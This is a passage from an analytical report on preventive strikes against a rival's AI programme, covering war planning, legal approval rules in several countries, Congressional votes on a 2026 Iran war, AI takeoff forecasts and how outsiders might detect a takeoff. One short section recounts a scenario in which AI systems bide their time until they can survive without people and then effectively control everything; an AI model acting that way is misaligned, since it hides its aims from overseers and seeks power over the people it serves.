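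A plan may also be aimed at the wrong target. If the United States had attacked China in 1964 and concentrated on plutonium production, China might still have been able to test its uranium bomb on schedule. In June 2025, the GBU-57 bomb was suited to Fordow, but not to a deeper site that Iran was reportedly about to open. The attackers also could not target enriched uranium without knowing where it was.

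A detailed plan can also make an attack look easier than it is. Klein complains that American political leaders often saw a plan only at the end of the process, when it offered them a single option. Reviews during planning are meant to prevent this, but Price found that they lasted about 45 minutes and that staff in Washington reduced whole war plans to single slides. A president who sees only the slide may know how the bombers will reach the target but not what could go wrong afterwards.

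Other departments also tend to join the planning late. Klein notes that planners usually wrote the section on working with them after the main plan was approved. The same weakness appeared in 2026, when the group planning the war with Iran left out the treasury and energy secretaries.

Klein's warning about relying on one option comes from Germany's Schlieffen Plan, which required Germany to defeat France quickly, before Russia could mobilise fully. The plan made Germany faster, but its precise railway timetables made it harder for leaders to change their minds, because stopping the trains would have thrown the army into confusion while its enemies continued to mobilise. In Klein's account, this left political leaders little time to negotiate in 1914.

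## Legal and political approval at home

Even when forces are ready to attack, someone with the authority to do so must order the strike. In the United States, the president can order an air strike and report to Congress afterwards. Israeli law requires a vote by ministers beforehand, and German law normally requires one by parliament. British governments have asked for Parliament's approval in some cases but not others. In China, the legislature formally has power over war, but party leaders would almost certainly decide.

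### The United States

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Congress last declared war during the Second World War. *The war powers resolution on the Iran war* (Jacobson, 2026) explains that presidents have since started most military action on their own authority, and that Congress has usually given any consent by passing an authorisation for the use of military force. Congress can pass an authorisation quickly when it agrees. It did so three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but took about three weeks to approve President George W. Bush's 2002 request for authority to use force against Iraq.

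The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress approves. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to leave safely. The 60 days start when the report is submitted or due, so a president who uses the full 48 hours has 62 days, according to *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026).

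Both deadlines fall after an attack has begun. The resolution also requires presidents to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", but a briefing can satisfy that. Under another clause, presidents may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, a specific authorisation or an attack on the United States. A preventive strike without a vote meets none of these conditions. But administrations of both parties have claimed an independent power to use force, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Didn’t Need Congressional Approval for Iran Strike* notes in defending the June 2025 attack.

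The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch treats as binding, limits that claimed power with a two-part test. The attack must serve sufficiently important national interests, and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" must not amount to a war that needs approval from Congress (Anderson, 2026, *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*).

The first part rules out very little, because the office asks only whether a president could reasonably think an important interest was at stake. The second part could matter more, since lawyers are supposed to consider the risk of escalation. But the office set a high threshold in its opinion on the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. It cited the deployments of about 20,000 troops to Haiti and Bosnia in the 1990s as operations that did not need a vote, and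 used American casualties in Vietnam and Iraq as a guide to what would count as war. It also treated air power as less of a problem than ground troops.

A raid on a single reactor would pass this test easily. An attack on a nuclear-armed country should be much harder to justify, because retaliation could kill far more Americans than those wars did. Even then, the test probably wouldn't stop a determined president. In Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith wrote that he knew of no case in which government lawyers had used the test to deny a president the authority to attack.

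### Israel, Britain and Germany

Israel's Basic Law on the government allows the state to start a war only if the full cabinet decides to. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, does not have to approve. The government must inform a Knesset committee as soon as possible, which can be after the attack.

In April 2018 the Knesset extended this requirement to major military operations that would almost certainly lead to war, and let the full cabinet delegate the decision to a smaller committee of ministers, in practice the security cabinet. The same amendment let the prime minister and defence minister decide alone in extreme circumstances. The Knesset repealed that power in July, after critics objected that it left a decision on war to two people. An Israeli prime minister still needs a vote before attacking, but the vote can be very fast. On 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel,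 the security cabinet formally approved a war. The votes on Osirak in 1980 and Syria in 2007 took longer because ministers disagreed.

British prime ministers can legally use force without asking Parliament, under powers inherited from the Crown. Tony Blair held a vote in the House of Commons before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and later governments accepted a convention that the Commons should have a chance to debate before troops go into action. The Cabinet Manual, the government's guide to its own procedures, records this convention with an exception for emergencies. No court enforces the convention, and the government decides what counts as an emergency. Britain bombed Houthi forces in Yemen in January 2024 without a vote.

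The government's own legal advice can be a more serious obstacle in Britain. Anderson writes that in early 2026 Britain reportedly refused an American request to use British bases for the attack on Iran because it thought the operation was probably illegal. It agreed to help with defensive action after Iran attacked other countries in the region.

Germany has the strictest rule of the three. The Constitutional Court held in 1994 that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must consent to armed deployments abroad, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government can act first if there is immediate danger, but it must then seek approval at once and withdraw if the Bundestag refuses. In 2015 the court ruled that if an urgent operation is already over, the government only has to inform parliament. A one-night air strike could therefore in theory go ahead without a vote, although the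 government would have to show that the strike could not wait.

The German procedure can also be quick. In December 2015 the Bundestag approved reconnaissance flights and other support for the campaign against Islamic State three days after the cabinet did. But in that case France had asked for help after the terrorist attacks in Paris, and the governing parties had a large majority. A preventive strike would probably take longer to debate. Germany's constitution also bans preparing a war of aggression, so lawyers might stop the plan before it reached parliament.

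### China

China is the threatened state in Delaney's study of AI deterrence, so its procedures may matter more than those of any European country. They are also the hardest to study. Under China's constitution, the National People's Congress, the legislature, decides questions of war and peace, but it normally meets only once a year. Between meetings, its Standing Committee can declare a state of war only if China is attacked or has to honour a defence treaty, and neither condition would cover a preventive strike.

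This probably matters little in practice. The legislature has never rejected a major proposal from the Communist Party's leaders, and China invaded Vietnam in 1979 without declaring war. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces. Formally, the party and the state each have their own commission, but the two normally have the same members. Xi Jinping, who leads the party, chairs the commission and has final responsibility for its work.

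Outsiders do not know whether Xi would order a strike alone or first seek agreement from the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's small top leadership group. Nor do they know whether any general could safely tell him that a plan was likely to fail. Xi has removed several members of the Central Military Commission since 2023, which may have made the remaining members more obedient and more reluctant to give him bad news.

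Even a dominant Chinese leader may face internal opposition. North Korea's request for troops reached Mao Zedong on 1 October 1950. Several of his colleagues opposed entering the Korean War, and Mao hesitated when the Soviet Union would not promise immediate air support. Chinese forces crossed the border on 19 October, 18 days after the request. China had already moved troops to the border that summer, so its leaders spent most of the 18 days deciding. The party's leadership works differently now, so this case is weak evidence of how long Xi would take.

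### Responses to chemical attacks in Syria

The best available comparison of decisions with and without a vote comes from Western governments' responses to three chemical attacks in Syria. The strikes they considered or carried out were meant to punish Syria for using chemical weapons and to deter it from using them again, so they were not preventive strikes.

| | 2013 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
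| Chemical attack | Ghouta, 21 August | Khan Shaykhun, 4 April | Douma, 7 April |
| Vote before a strike | Commons refused on 29 August; Obama then turned to Congress | None | None |
| Result | No strike | US missile strike | US, British and French strikes |
| Time from chemical attack to strike | | Less than 3 days | About 6 days |

In 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, recalled Parliament from its summer break to vote on military action in Syria, and lost by 285 to 272. The vote was not legally binding, but he ruled out British participation that night. Two days later President Obama announced that he had decided the United States should strike, but would first ask Congress for approval. He said he believed he could act without it.

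Congress was on holiday until 9 September, so Obama's choice to seek its approval meant waiting at least nine days. A Senate committee approved the use of force by 10 votes to 7, but many members of both parties were opposed, and Obama might well have lost the vote. Then Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. On 10 September Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, and four days later the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove the weapons. Neither chamber voted on the strike.

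Donald Trump did not ask Congress for approval before striking Syria in 2017 or 2018. Theresa May joined the 2018 strikes without a vote in the Commons. Parliament was on holiday, as it had been in 2013, but she had about six days in which to recall it. She argued that speed and secrecy were essential, and answered questions in the Commons after the attack. British law was the same as in 2013, but May had seen Cameron lose his vote that year, which also gave her a reason not to ask.

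The vote accounts for only part of the difference between 2013 and the later cases. Obama was more worried than Trump about being drawn into the Syrian war, and he may have turned to Congress partly because he was unsure about attacking. The 2017 strike hit a single air base, so the military had little to prepare. Punitive strikes are also easier to approve than preventive ones in one respect, because a chemical attack produces victims and evidence that everyone can see. Advocates of a preventive strike would have to persuade people about something that had not happened yet.

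The comparison is still useful for measuring delay. Obama said he had already decided to strike, and asking Congress would have added at least nine days. Those days also gave other governments time to offer him an alternative.

### Legal arguments over the attacks on Iran

In both 2025 and 2026 the administration explained its legal position to Congress only after the attack had started. In a letter of 23 June 2025, it described the bombing of three nuclear sites as "limited in scope and purpose" (Manes 2025, *White House Releases Letter Notifying Congress of Iran Strikes*). Trump relied on his constitutional powers under US law and on helping Israel defend itself under international law. The day before the bombing, Anderson (2025) predicted in *The Law of Going to War With Iran* that the executive branch would probably think Trump had the authority he needed.

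The report of 2 March 2026 used similar language for a much larger war, citing the protection of American forces, the American homeland and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, as well as the defence of Israel. The State Department's legal adviser published a fuller argument on 21 April, almost two months after the war began. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* calls this timing unusual. However, government lawyers may have given private advice before the war.

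The legal adviser described the war as "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict with Iran", as reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). A state at peace normally has to show that it is responding to an armed attack or, on the wider view, to an imminent one. A state already at war does not have to show this again for each new operation, although its actions must still be necessary and proportionate. The evidence that an Iranian attack was imminent was weak, and the administration could avoid having to prove it by treating the fighting since 2024 as one continuous conflict.

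A government striking a rival's AI programme in peacetime could not easily argue that it was continuing earlier fighting. But Trump's lawyers also maintain that the UN Charter does not limit the president's powers under American law. They rely on a 1989 Justice Department opinion, which Chris Fonzone, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, described as thin and highly contested, according to Brookings' *Using military force in Iran*.

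### The votes in Congress

No vote was held on either attack before the bombing began. Senator Tim Kaine introduced a resolution against unauthorised war with Iran on 16 June 2025, while Trump was still deciding. Under the Senate's special procedure, a committee can hold such a resolution for ten days before a senator can force a vote. American aircraft bombed Iran five days after Kaine introduced his. AP's *Senate rejects Democratic bid to restrain Trump on Iran* (2025) reported that the Senate rejected the resolution on 27 June.

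Both chambers had already scheduled debates on Iran when the war began on 28 February 2026. They voted the following week, and both resolutions failed. Lack of time was a poor excuse here, because the month-long build-up was widely reported.

The attack may also have changed how some members voted. Senator Todd Young had supported limits on further military action in Venezuela in January 2026, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (2026) quotes him arguing that restricting Trump's options while American forces were fighting would increase the danger. Senator Josh Hawley said that only the use of ground troops needed congressional approval, a rule that would exempt almost any preventive air strike.

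Opposition grew as the war continued. In June both chambers adopted a concurrent resolution telling Trump to stop, but concurrent resolutions do not go to the president for signature, and a 1983 Supreme Court decision makes it very doubtful that they can bind a president. A joint resolution would have the force of law, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Senate refused to take up a joint resolution the day after it adopted the concurrent one, according to the vote record in ARLnow's *S.J.Res. 185* (2026).

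Two Republican absences helped the June resolution pass, according to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026). ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026) reports that the Senate had voted 14 times by late September and adopted only that resolution. The table lists the most important votes.

| Date | Chamber | For and against | Result | Source |
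|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | Senate | 47–53 | Rejected a joint resolution | AP |
| 4 March 2026 | Senate | 47–53 | Rejected a joint resolution | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 5 March | House | 212–219 | Blocked a concurrent resolution | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 16 April | House | 213–214 | Rejected a concurrent resolution | Anderson |
| 30 April | Senate | 47–50 | Rejected a joint resolution | Anderson |
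| 19 May | Senate | 50–47 | Released a joint resolution from committee | Jacobson |
| 3 June | House | 215–208 | Adopted a concurrent resolution | Jacobson |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Adopted the House's resolution | Roll Call |
| 24 June | Senate | 47–50 | Refused to take up a joint resolution | ARLnow |
| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | Rejected another House resolution | ABC News |

In *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, Zengerle (2026) writes that the June vote was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities. That seems true only of concurrent resolutions. Congress passed joint resolutions to end American support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen in 2019 and against further action in Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed both.

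### What happened at 60 days

The limit for the 2026 war fell on 1 May. That day Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since the ceasefire of 7 April. But the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and on 19 April it had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. American forces were striking Iran again by 8 May.

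Earlier presidents had also argued that a pause in fighting ends the 60 days and that new fighting starts another 60. Anderson writes that they generally did so for separate incidents, such as President Biden's strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria. Trump applied the argument to a war he was openly threatening to resume. On 10 July he notified Congress that fighting had resumed, according to Roll Call's *Congress splits on two war powers resolution votes* (2026). By his argument, the second 60 days would have ended in early September, unless the pause in bombing at the end of July stopped the count again. In November he was still saying the war would continue.

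### Do approval rules restrain a first strike?

Goldsmith thinks presidents face only political limits on using force, because government lawyers almost always find a justification, courts stay out of disputes over war, and Congress tends to act only after a disaster. The record on Iran supports most of this. Trump started two attacks without a vote in Congress. After Congress told him to stop in June 2026, his administration called the effort "poorly timed and meaningless", and American strikes resumed two weeks later.

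The opposing view is that the law influences what leaders attempt and how long they continue. Anderson argues that a president can justify a limited strike more easily than a long war, and that the limited scale of the June 2025 attack helped keep it relatively uncontroversial. This is plausible, but Trump also had other reasons to fear a long war, and the law did not keep him from launching a much larger attack eight months later.

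Fonzone makes a related case for the 60-day limit, arguing that even presidents who found ways around it in Kosovo and Libya tended to wind down their operations soon afterwards. This is true of Kosovo, where NATO stopped bombing after 78 days, but its operation in Libya continued for more than five months past the limit. The deadline changed at least one vote during the Iran war. Senator Susan Collins switched sides on 30 April because she thought fighting beyond 60 days would be illegal.

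Congress has more power over a long war because the president needs money for it. Zengerle (2026), in *Explainer-Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*, reports that Trump asked for a defence budget of $1.5 trillion and a further $67 billion for the war. His party then lost heavily in the November 2026 elections. But the new Democratic majorities will be too small to override a veto, as Anderson (2026) points out in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*. They will have to attach limits to spending bills that Trump needs to sign. Neither the elections nor these limits would affect a strike that was over in one night.

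The effect on leaders beforehand is harder to measure, because Congress never votes on a strike that a president quietly drops. Obama's retreat from striking Syria in 2013 is the clearest American example, though he chose to ask Congress. The Israeli evidence is stronger, if Ehud Barak is right that two ministers blocked an attack on Iran in 2011. Those ministers could withhold their votes before an attack began, whereas members of Congress usually vote after a strike has taken place.

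These cases suggest that approval can add less than a day where one leader decides or ministers already agree, and roughly three days to three weeks where a legislature votes on a request it is willing to grant. A leader who expects to lose that vote has a strong reason not to hold it. In Britain and the United States the law would probably let the leader act without one, so waiting for a legislature would be unlikely to make a government miss a short deadline.

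## How much time an AI takeoff might leave

Estimates of how long an AI takeoff would last range from days to more than ten years. No takeoff has happened, so forecasters rely on trends in AI progress and on guesses about how much faster research would go if AI did it. Most of them estimate the time until superintelligence exists. But a government considering a strike would have until the leading country's advantage became decisive, which might happen well after superintelligence arrives, or never.

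### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a takeoff that starts when AI can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The next step is an AI that matches the best human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. That AI could replace the company's researchers as well. The last step is superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional.

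In this model, automating coding speeds up research only to a point, because a company has limited computing power for experiments. A fast takeoff therefore depends mostly on research taste. An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, which helps it build a successor with even better taste. But good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. That happened in 38 per cent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving.

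Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, ran the model with his own settings in December 2025. It gave a 26 per cent chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 per cent chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 per cent. He raised the three-year figure more because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which would take longer to have an effect than better software. In a later interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he gave a median of two years and a roughly one-in-five chance of more than ten.

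In August 2026 the group revised the model to include the time a company needs to retrain its AI before it can benefit from new discoveries. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, though Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves, which partly offset the change. Another forecaster thought there was a 25 per cent chance that steps missing from the model would make even the fastest takeoff last at least six months. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically possible, so regulation or a deliberate pause would make a takeoff last longer.

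### Years of progress in months

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how many years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, could happen in one year after AI took over AI research. Their simulation starts with AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It holds computing power constant, so all further progress comes from better software.

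Their central guess is that software would then improve eight times as fast as it did in 2020–24. They assume its efficiency has been doubling every three months, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. They also attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power, so an eightfold speed-up in software, with no new computers, would produce about four years of ordinary progress in a year if the pace held steady.

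Whether it would stay the same depends on what extra research effort achieves. If doubling the effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software, the next doubling comes sooner and progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They see about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate at first. The AI Futures Project's comparable figure is 38 per cent, the share of simulations in which better taste alone was enough. Davidson and Houlden relied on past gains in software efficiency, while the AI Futures Project looked at how quickly AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on various tests.

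| Forecast | What happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Full automation of coding leads to superintelligence within 1 year | 30% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | The same, within 3 years | 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | About 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | At least 3 years of progress within 4 months | About 40% |
| Davidson and Houlden | At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | About 20% |
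| Davidson and Houlden | At least 10 years of progress within 4 months | About 10% |

The two sets of forecasts are not directly comparable, because three years of progress might not be enough to reach superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden note that it took three years to get from GPT-2, an early language model, to ChatGPT. They put little faith in their exact figures. They assume that nobody pauses to test for safety or assess legal risk, but a company would probably keep adding computers, which would make progress faster than in their simulation. They doubt that 30 years of progress could fit into one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, but Davidson and Houlden's estimate rests on much more evidence about modern AI than he had.

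### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI could improve its own algorithms by more than about a factor of ten in total, according to Davidson and Houlden. The effective computing power behind leading AI systems, which counts both better algorithms and more chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year. On this view, those improvements would amount to only about a year of progress at the recent rate. Erdil also expects automation to arrive later than many forecasters do. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but a takeoff that came late could still be fast.

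If software improvements alone are not enough, a takeoff would also need better chips or more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, compares how long each kind of improvement takes. Training a new leading AI system takes about three months, although developers can make smaller improvements to an existing one faster. Putting a new chip design into production and making enough chips takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. Forethought gives about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress, but about 90 per cent if AI and robots could also design chips and build factories. Progress that depended on factories might start slowly and become very fast later.

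The type of intelligence explosion would affect which country leads as well as how long the takeoff lasts. Forethought expects an explosion in software alone to happen first in the United States, while one that relied on factories might involve China more because of its strong industrial base.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing most of the research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

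A newer acceleration seems to owe more to AI itself. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main measurement of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

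METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

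In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version of its report, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability. If so, Davidson and Houlden's even split between software and computing power may understate how much AI could achieve through software alone. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a shortage of it could slow a takeoff.

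OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success at such short tasks does not show that an AI could direct a research programme.

The evidence on research taste is mixed. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. That length doubled every four months in the original version, and the update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research,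 suggest that one recent Claude model matches human experts in research taste when the answer can be checked. AI may therefore be close to human level at choosing experiments with measurable results, but still poor at deciding what is worth studying.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that AI's judgement will improve as fast as its coding, which is its least supported part.

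### How far ahead the leader is

China is probably three to seven months behind the United States in AI, measured at the normal pace of progress. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity, which matters more for military power, Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind.

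In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters found that China was about four months behind on a broad index, but they thought the true gap was probably larger. With a four-month gap, China would already have had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April, and the forecasters saw no sign of one.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. If American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is larger than the public one. Theft could shrink the lead suddenly. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, China steals the leading American company's model and is then only a few months behind.

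Leads between American companies are harder to measure because each company keeps its best models private. These leads matter to a government planning a strike, since destroying one company's computers would achieve little if another American company were only a month or two behind.

### From superintelligence to usable power

A superintelligent AI could design a weapon quickly, but somebody would still have to build it. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects delays between ideas and their military use because engineering and production take time and forces need to practise with new equipment. Building drone swarms, for example, would require factories and thousands of small decisions by people who may disagree. Some of these delays would shrink if robots did the building. Cyberattacks are the main exception because they need no new factories.

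One guess, from the *AI 2027* scenario, is that this stage takes about two years, from superintelligence to overwhelming power. In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Robots then build more robots throughout 2028, and by 2030 AI systems effectively control everything. The stage could be shorter. Lifland explains that the AI systems in the story don't rush and wait until they can survive without people.

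Fearon also argues that no advantage in AI would let a country safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea's nuclear weapons, for example, protect it from invasion by far richer countries. To remove a rival's protection, the country leading in AI would need either a near-perfect defence or the disarming first strike that Fearon thinks unlikely to work. Such a strike would require thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could test it in advance. A missile shield would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle bombs in instead.

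If Fearon is right, the leader might gain great wealth and win local wars but would never have a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. There would then be no deadline for preventing such an advantage. Time lags would also help the weaker side, which could disperse its weapons while the leader was still building new ones.

He concedes that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of leaders or officers, though he considers this fanciful. He also accepts that an AI that disabled all of an enemy's military communications could greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic. He takes no position on whether AI systems might themselves become a threat, which nuclear deterrence would probably do little to prevent. His argument is also about countries with nuclear weapons, and a rival without them would have much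 less protection.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how these uncertainties combine. Suppose the leader starts L months ahead and its advantage becomes decisive when it is G months ahead. The rival continues at the normal pace, while the leader advances s times as fast. In each month the leader makes s months of progress and the rival makes one, so the lead grows by s − 1 months. The time until the advantage is decisive is therefore:

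(G − L) / (s − 1)

If the leader is six months ahead and needs a 36-month lead to be decisive, it has to gain another 30 months. This takes 30 months at twice the rival's speed, 10 months at four times and about 3.3 months at ten times. Twice is close to METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed in late 2026 relative to its own earlier pace. Davidson and Houlden's central guess would give a speed of four times if progress stayed at its initial speed. They give about a 20 per cent chance of ten years of progress in one year, which corresponds to ten times.

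Nobody knows G. Thirty-six months is an arbitrary choice, and other values change the answer enormously:

| Lead needed for a decisive advantage | Leader twice as fast | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 2 months | About 3 weeks |
| 36 months | 30 months | 10 months | 3.3 months |
| 60 months | 54 months | 18 months | 6 months |

If Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of only months could be decisive, even the top row may overstate the time available. If Fearon is right, no value of G is large enough when the rival has nuclear weapons. The starting lead usually matters much less than G. If the leader moves at four times the rival's speed, starting three months ahead instead of six would lengthen the 10 months to 11.

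The result is also very sensitive to speed when the leader is only slightly faster. METR's analyses of Anthropic's progress gave speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the normal pace. If the rival stayed at the normal pace, the leader would take 25 years to gain the same 30 months at the lowest of those speeds and 16 months at the highest.

A constant speed is the least realistic assumption, because an intelligence explosion would accelerate. Suppose the leader is twice as fast as the rival for six months, four times as fast for the next six, and ten times as fast after that. It would reach the 36-month lead in a little under 13 months, but halfway through that period it would be only about 12 months ahead. A threatened government might think the lead was still manageable during that first half, and it might not notice anything for part of that time.

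The rival would probably speed up too, by automating its own research or copying the leader's. If the leader advanced at four times the normal pace and the rival at twice, the lead would grow by two months each month, and the 30-month gain would take 15 months instead of 10. The explosion might also end early. If it yielded only a year of ordinary progress, as Erdil and Barnett's view implies, a leader that began six months ahead could get at most 18 months ahead, short of the decisive lead of 36.

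Even with correct numbers, the formula would give only the time until the advantage became decisive. A strike might stop working sooner, for example if the leader copied its AI to many hidden sites or used it to build better defences. Under these assumptions, the calculated time is therefore the longest the window for a strike could be.

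## Recognising a rival's takeoff in time

A government cannot start deciding on a strike until someone in it believes that a rival's AI is taking off. Each week of a takeoff that passes before its officials notice leaves them a week less to act. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects outsiders to find it hard to monitor progress towards AGI with any precision. If he is right, a government might start deciding months late, or start because of a takeoff that isn't happening.

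### What outsiders can see

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI programme to watch. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small an AI facility would have to be for treaty inspectors to miss it. They measure size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Size of facility | Power draw | What a satellite can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | About 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers, unusual for such a small building |
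| 1,000 chips | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 chips | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A computer program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

The sites that matter most in a takeoff would probably be far larger than any in the table. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that power lines serving such sites are visible even in public satellite images. A state could still try to hide a site, perhaps by powering it with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000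 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest of these would be hard to hide.

Sales records are another source, because even secret state programmes usually buy chips through traceable channels at some point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only about three million, or 15 per cent of the world total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence service should be able to find more.

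Governments can also test a rival's published models, although these only show what the rival could do when it finished them, which may have been months earlier. Officials can also be slow to report on these models. Remler (2026) found in *Red Lines* that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all weeks or months after the models came out. The department finished the technical work before publishing, so officials may have known the results sooner than the public.

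Spies, whistleblowers and hackers can get information that satellites cannot. Delaney thinks American companies' security is probably too weak to stop China from following their technical work. A stolen model would be especially good evidence, because the thief could test it. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that stealing models could also help China keep up, which might reduce the danger the theft revealed.

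### What they cannot see

A software advance inside one company might leave no outward sign. Davidson and Houlden's simulation of an intelligence explosion holds computing power constant, so the company needs no new buildings, power lines or chips, and satellite images of its sites would look the same before and after. The company could use the same computers to answer customers' questions one month and to develop a successor AI the next. Sarah Kreps (in Kreps et al.) contrasts nuclear forces, whose missiles outsiders can count, with AI, where progress lies in data, private code and private computers.

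A reactor's progress is much easier to follow than an AI takeoff. Israeli intelligence could estimate when Osirak would start up, and even at Syria's secret reactor, the cooling channels were a clue to the start-up date. Officials argued about the dates, but a reactor starts up on a particular day, and engineers know what must happen first.

An AI takeoff may not begin with a single event that rivals can see. Members of Congress and security experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that the risks from advanced AI do not depend on a single technological milestone. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also allows that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable".

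### The Two Moonshots exercise

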